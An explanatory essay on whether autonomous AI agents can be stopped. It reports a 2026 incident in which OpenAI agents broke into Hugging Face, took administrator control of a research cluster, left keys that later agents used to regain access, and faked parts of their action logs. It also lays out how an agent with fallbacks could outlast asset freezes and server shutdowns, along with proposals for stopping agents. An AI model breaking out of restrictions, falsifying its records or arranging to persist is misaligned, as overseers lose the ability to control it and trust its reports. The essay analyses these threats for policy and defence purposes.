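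Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its security software uses a language model to pick out suspicious events from routine activity (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). When staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety rules blocked the requests, so the staff ran an open-weight model on their own computers instead. KQED reported that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI made the connection.

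Hugging Face ended the intrusion, but the attack had already slowed. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators METR identified. METR does not know why, and nobody can say how much further the agents would have gone if those runs had continued.

Cutting the agents off from Hugging Face also did not stop them inside OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain access, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The earlier agents had not needed to copy themselves for the work to continue, because the material they left remained available after their runs ended.

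OpenAI then disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. On 29 July, six days after reporting that all versions of the model were off, it found one more and shut it down. Even a company that owns the computers and the models can evidently struggle to be sure it has stopped everything.

METR's investigation relied on data from OpenAI, which could remove non-public information. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, so the account of those comes from the company. METR also had to rely on AI to read most of the material. Agents had faked parts of the record of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. METR saw only small trials of such faking, but could not rule out that it had missed larger ones.

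### The states' response

The two companies ended the attack, and governments became involved afterwards. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by 16 July, when it still did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August to demand an explanation. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August.

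California had more leverage over OpenAI than most states because its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had approved the company's restructuring as a for-profit in 2025 in return for binding security commitments, including a committee to review each model's safety. By early September he had opened an investigation into the company, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta said he was also watching whether the wider AI industry complies with state law, including consumer protection and data security rules.

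Bonta had an obvious company to investigate, because OpenAI had trained the models, started the agents and paid for their computing. It may be harder to prove that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, since no person directed the agents to Hugging Face. The warnings in May and June will probably help the state, because they show that some OpenAI staff had seen agents get around their restrictions weeks before the break-in.

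## What carries over from contracts to a deployed AI agent

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could switch them off. An agent with its own money and no company behind it would still need several services for as long as it ran, and somebody would have to supply each of them. A contract needs only the chain, so such an agent may be easier to stop than Tornado Cash, although some researchers expect it to be just as hard.

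### Six things an agent needs

| Need | Who supplies it | Can a state reach the supplier? | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | An AI company, or anyone with a downloaded copy | The company, yes; everyone with a copy, no | Another company's model, or a downloadable one |
| Computing power | Cloud companies, or people who rent out their machines | Large companies, easily; small hosts, with effort | Another host, or hacked computers |
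| Network access | Internet providers and companies that run blockchain nodes | Yes, within its territory | A host in another country |
| Accounts | Social media, email and freelance platforms | Usually | A new account, perhaps in a helper's name |
| Spendable money | Customers, investors and stablecoin issuers | Issuers and exchanges, yes | Ether or bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze |
| Human helpers | The deployer, supporters and hired workers | Yes, once it identifies them | Other people |

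A state can quickly cut off a model that an AI agent depends on. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. An agent built on either model would have lost access to it, wherever the agent's server was and however much money the agent had. But the agent could have switched to another company's model, and the government would then have needed a second order. A method of bypassing Anthropic's safeguards had prompted the order. Anthropic trained a filter to block that method and had restored access worldwide by 1 July.

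Computing power is harder to cut off because it has more suppliers. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes markets such as Akash and io.net, where anyone can rent out a processor and software matches hosts with customers. Hosts that offer enclaves can't see what a customer is running, so they may have no reason to suspect they should unplug the machine.

### What downloadable models change

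A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and a suitable computer can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, no state can recall every copy, so publication is about as irreversible as putting an immutable contract on a chain. But Ethereum's nodes will run a contract for anyone who pays the fee, while a published model doesn't run until somebody provides a computer for it.

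The computer an agent needs depends on the size of its model. Hu and Rong give the example of a compressed model with 27 billion parameters (individual weights) running on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer. At four bits per parameter, that model takes up 13.5 gigabytes. A trillion-parameter model at the same precision would take up 500 gigabytes, more than six data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold. Large models therefore need expensive hardware that few companies make.

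Scarce hardware limits how many copies of a large model can run more than it limits whether one can run at all, because a single copy doesn't need much hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a group of computers that no authority monitors.

A developer that keeps a model private may still be unable to destroy it. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and *The Closing Window* calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Some models never had a single owner. Hu and Rong cite two, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, that participants trained over the internet in projects open to strangers. An order to one participant would not have stopped the others.

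### An agent that rents computing by the hour

Suppose an agent writes product descriptions for online shops and earns $60 a day in USDC. It pays $0.50 an hour for a server and $1.50 an hour to an AI company for its model, or $48 a day. It has saved $4,800 in USDC and $480 in ether, and its suppliers accept both. The person who deployed it kept no password or key.

The state first has to find the agent's suppliers, which could take hours or months. The agent's payments help, because the blockchain shows regular transfers to the host and the AI company. Investigators who recognise either company's address can ask that company about the customer. Sending the money through a mixer would obscure this trail.

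**Freezing the agent's stablecoins.** Circle froze stolen USDC within 40 minutes of the Binance theft, so it could probably freeze the agent's $4,800 in savings within a day of deciding to. Customers could then no longer pay USDC to that address. The agent's ether would last ten days, but it could create a new address in seconds without anyone's permission and give it to customers. With a surplus of $12 a day, it could replace the lost savings in 400 days. Circle could freeze the new address too, and the agent would struggle to hide each address from Circle while showing it to customers.

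**Cutting off its model.** The AI company could close the agent's account in minutes. The agent would stop immediately, with its money untouched. Without a model to reason with, it could not work out how to find another. An ordinary program could make the switch, but only if someone (possibly the agent itself) had installed it beforehand. If the program switches to a downloadable model that raises the agent's total costs to $55 a day, and the agent then earns only $45, it loses $10 a day and its savings last about 17 months. If Circle has also frozen its USDC, the remaining ether lasts 48 days, even if customers pay to a new address.

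Arresting this agent's deployer could take months, and reaching a final verdict could take years. US prosecutors charged Roman Storm a year after the Tornado Cash sanctions, and he is still awaiting a retrial. An arrest would not affect the agent, because its deployer cannot control it. If he had kept a password, a court could order him to use it, and the agent might stop the same day. Investigators should therefore find out what a deployer still controls before deciding how much an arrest could achieve.

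The host could also shut down the server. If the agent's only copy and only key were there, that would end the agent and leave its money stuck. With a backup and a program ready to start it on another server, the agent could be running again within the hour.

| Measure | Time to carry out, once the state has found the target | Agent with no fallback | Agent with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze its USDC | Less than a day | Stops after 10 days | Loses $4,800 and continues |
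| Close its model account | Minutes | Stops at once | Lasts about 17 months |
| Do both | Less than a day | Stops at once | Lasts 48 days |
| Shut down its server | Minutes | Stops at once | Restarts elsewhere |
| Prosecute its deployer | Months or years | Continues | Continues |

These times depend on the invented prices, but two points should hold more widely. First, preparation matters more than wealth, since an unprepared agent with a million dollars would also stop when it lost its model. Second, measures that would each only weaken an agent can stop it when a state combines them.

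### Harder to stop than a contract, and easier

A contract stays at one address and always follows the same code. When some Ethereum builders refused to include Tornado Cash transactions, the pools could not respond, and users had to wait for another builder. An agent could look for a willing builder itself, change its address or move to another host.

An agent could also pay people to do what it can't. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a website where agents hire people for physical tasks, and imagine an agent recruiting couriers to distribute drugs. More ordinarily, an agent could hire someone to open an account that requires an identity document.

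An agent that can do these things may not do them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that existing arguments about AI systems resisting shutdown need substantial further assumptions and evidence. This is a good reason not to assume that any capable agent will try to survive, but it applies less to an agent whose deployer has told it to keep running, which is the case Qu and colleagues mainly analyse.

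The agent's main weakness compared with a contract is its running costs. A Tornado Cash pool that nobody used for ten years would still work if Ethereum was still running. The agent in the example would run out of money after 110 days without customers, even if no government tried to stop it.

Agents are also easier to deceive than contracts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic consortium IC3, cites an attack on ElizaOS, a platform for building agents. Researchers could make an agent transfer assets to an attacker by manipulating the information it used as context. Police could perhaps empty an agent's wallet this way, much as volunteers used a flaw in The DAO to rescue most of its money. Police would need legal authority, and a method that worked on one agent might fail on another.

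### How strong is the case that agents will be unstoppable?

Allen and colleagues define "unstoppable autonomous agents" as autonomous agents that cannot be shut down. Someone might build such an agent to persist, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape its restrictions and copy itself. Their survey cites evidence that agents' abilities are growing quickly. The length of tasks they can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and models have created working copies of themselves on the same machine. In tests of copying to outside computers, models could rent servers and write self-spreading programs but could not complete the whole process. Identity checks were a particular obstacle.

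The consortium proposes two kinds of safeguard for agents that use blockchains. The first limits an agent in advance, for example by capping its daily spending in a contract that it can't change. The second is a circuit breaker, which suspends an agent's permissions if its spending suddenly accelerates or its behaviour departs from what its deployer declared. Allen and colleagues prefer these safeguards to reputation, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. They leave open how anyone would detect and shut down an unstoppable agent on decentralised infrastructure.

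The best objection to the survey's analysis is that it names a category, unstoppable agents, without showing that any agent belongs to it. An agent can't be called unstoppable until someone has seriously tried to stop it, and the survey describes no such attempt. The survey's protections also suit only agents that escape, not those built to be unstoppable. A spending cap of $50 a day would limit an escaped agent with the costs in the example to a single copy, as long as it had no other source of money. But someone who wants to build an unstoppable agent will leave out the cap.

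The abstract of *Is Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Governable?* (Hu, Rong and Tay, 2025) likens the resilience of decentralised AI to that of a spreading virus. It calls the technology "ungovernable" in the conventional sense because it crosses borders, uses code that nobody can change and adapts to survive.

In their 2026 paper, Hu and Rong distinguish two problems. In an "accountability gap", a state can't find anyone responsible for a system. In an "incapacitation gap", it can find someone, but that person can't change or stop the system. Their main example of the second is Tornado Cash, whose pools kept running after a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to prison. They conclude that laws addressed to people will fail and that rules must be built into the infrastructure that agents use.

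That conclusion gives too little weight to the people who use and support the code. Deposits to Tornado Cash fell by 74 percent after the sanctions, and most of the largest withdrawal relayers left for good. Hu and Rong acknowledge the fall in use, but they write that the threat of imprisonment had no effect on the protocol's operation, and they count the case as a failure of deterrence because the code survived. An agent that lost three-quarters of its customers would probably go bankrupt, so the same pressure that only reduced the use of Tornado Cash could stop an agent.

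Their main example of an AI system beyond control, Spore.fun, is also weaker than they suggest. They write that even its deployers cannot terminate the agents, but their earlier study of it reported that the developers had a kill switch.

Hu and Rong accept that a state can still reach the people who build the infrastructure, such as the makers of enclave chips and the maintainers of blockchain software. They discuss two draft Ethereum standards that could build in rules for agents. ERC-8004 would create public registers of agents' identities and records, and other agents could refuse to deal with unregistered ones. ERC-8183 would hold a payment until an evaluator approves the work. Both standards apply only to agents that use them. An agent could also move to a more permissive chain, but it would have to find customers there.

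Qu and colleagues make a more modest claim, that "centralized control affects prevalence, not existence". Cloud companies and governments can make self-funding agents rarer, but someone will always be able to run one in another country or with another provider. They add that rare agents can still matter, as early malware and botnets did.

The best reply to Qu and colleagues is their own condition for survival, that new copies outpace takedowns. If copies start at a rate of 0.05 per day and disappear at 0.04, stricter checks by hosts that cut the starting rate by a quarter, to 0.0375, would eventually make a family of copies die out. Controls that make agents rare enough can therefore end a particular family, but Qu and colleagues are right that someone could launch another, so a state would have to keep enforcing its controls.

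### Who would keep an agent running?

Most of Tornado Cash's users stayed away after the sanctions, probably because they had something to lose, such as an exchange account. An agent's supporters have different reasons for continuing to support it.

Investors in an agent's token most closely resemble the mixer's users. They buy it hoping to sell at a profit, and they usually need an exchange to turn the proceeds into ordinary money. If exchanges refused to list the token, investors would probably avoid it, and an agent funded by token sales would then lose its income. But people who already hold the token have a reason to keep the agent running, and a few wealthy holders could pay its bills for years.

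Hosts are more like withdrawal relayers, who earned small fees and had little reason to risk prison. The host in the example earns $12 a day from the agent, so a credible threat of prosecution should be enough to make it drop the agent. But this works only if the host knows which customer is the agent, and an enclave can prevent it from finding out. Hired workers may not know that their employer is an agent, let alone a banned one, so warning the hiring website would probably achieve more than prosecuting the workers.

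Users attached to a model may be the hardest group to deter. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Many users protested, and some described the old model as a friend or partner. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026 despite further protests. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1 percent of users chose the model each day, though given ChatGPT's size that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

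The protesters could delay the withdrawal but not prevent it, because only OpenAI had the weights. If the weights had been public, supporters could have run the model themselves after the withdrawal, and one person with suitable hardware and enough money could have run it for many others.

Deterrence would also spread less easily among users of AI companions. Scaring some users away from a mixer makes it less useful to the rest, which gives them a reason to leave too, while a companion works just as well for one user after others have gone. But protesting against a company carries almost no risk, so we can't infer from the GPT-4o campaign how many people would break the law to keep a model. Casual users would probably stop if they faced legal risk, as most of Tornado Cash's did, but a small committed group might not.

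Users who are attached to an AI agent can also vote and lobby against a ban before it takes effect. *The Closing Window* lists AI companions among the reasons the public might oppose restraints on AI, and suggests letting people keep using existing systems while governments restrict the development of new ones. That could reduce opposition to general restraints, but it doesn't help when a state needs to stop the system people are attached to.

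### Proposals for stopping agents

#### Duties on computing providers

Every agent needs a computer, so several proposals begin with hosts. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance platforms, which would help authorities find the machines a rogue agent is using. The IC3 survey supports this idea, since it found that identity checks stopped models from copying themselves. Hired helpers could get around the checks, but each one costs money and is another person investigators might find.

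Perez calls for emergency powers to order infrastructure-level stops, and for a duty to maintain a working means of stopping an agent at every point where someone could halt it. He surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when the system could run again. Lawmakers have started to consider the problem with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026.

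New legal powers alone may not be enough. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm from AI, and they found no stop in about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Where a stop had been possible in principle, cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of economic or informational harm mostly lacked legal or institutional authority. Judging what could have stopped an incident is partly guesswork, but the difference supports Perez's proposal to require both the technical means and the power to use them.

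*The Closing Window* also recommends that new AI chips have to prove their location to work, and that governments steer small buyers towards renting computing from large data centres. Both measures would make agents that run on large models easier to find, but would do little about chips already sold or small models on home computers. They would also give a few cloud companies more power over everyone else's computing.

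#### Assets and legal status

Freezing an agent's assets is already practical when they are stablecoins. Allen and colleagues note that systems such as x402, which handles automatic payments between programs, run overwhelmingly on stablecoins because prices in ether or Solana's currency change too much. An agent that avoids stablecoins is safer from a freeze but finds it harder to do business.

Qu and colleagues also consider giving agents a limited legal personality, similar to a company's. Others could then sue an agent, and a court could fine it or require it to carry insurance or deposit a bond. If an agent had to deposit $10,000 before it could use a freelance platform, the state could take that money without finding the agent's wallet.

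This would work best for agents whose deployers want them to trade openly. Someone who releases an agent to commit fraud has no reason to register it. A deployer could also set up a separate legal person to take the blame for harm he expected, so Qu and colleagues would keep people liable if they materially helped with the deployment or profited from it. A related proposal is a company that humans own and AI systems operate. This gives plaintiffs someone to sue, but Hu and Rong point out that the owners may still be unable to stop the agent.

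A different approach is to make agents prove that they are authorised to do each task. Roberts (2026), in *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*, describes such a standard, called "proof of control", from the Advanced AI Society, a group that includes several prominent figures from the cryptocurrency industry. The standard would also prevent agents from falsifying their activity logs. It could help a website or bank refuse an agent that had escaped its owner's control, but it would not stop the agent from dealing with services that did not ask for proof.

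#### Emergency measures

Governments might have to consider much more drastic steps if an AI had already spread worldwide. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) studied three steps that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. He assumed that the AI posed an imminent, catastrophic threat.

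The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while power grids failed. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

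The second measure, shutting down the internet, would interrupt essential services everywhere and probably still leave some connections working. The third, releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one, would be more precise, but nobody knows whether it would work, and those programs might also escape control. Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together before a crisis.

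His analysis covers only the extreme case and deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he considers likely to be critical to a wider strategy. An order to each host would be enough to stop an agent running on a few rented servers, provided that investigators found every server before the agent moved.
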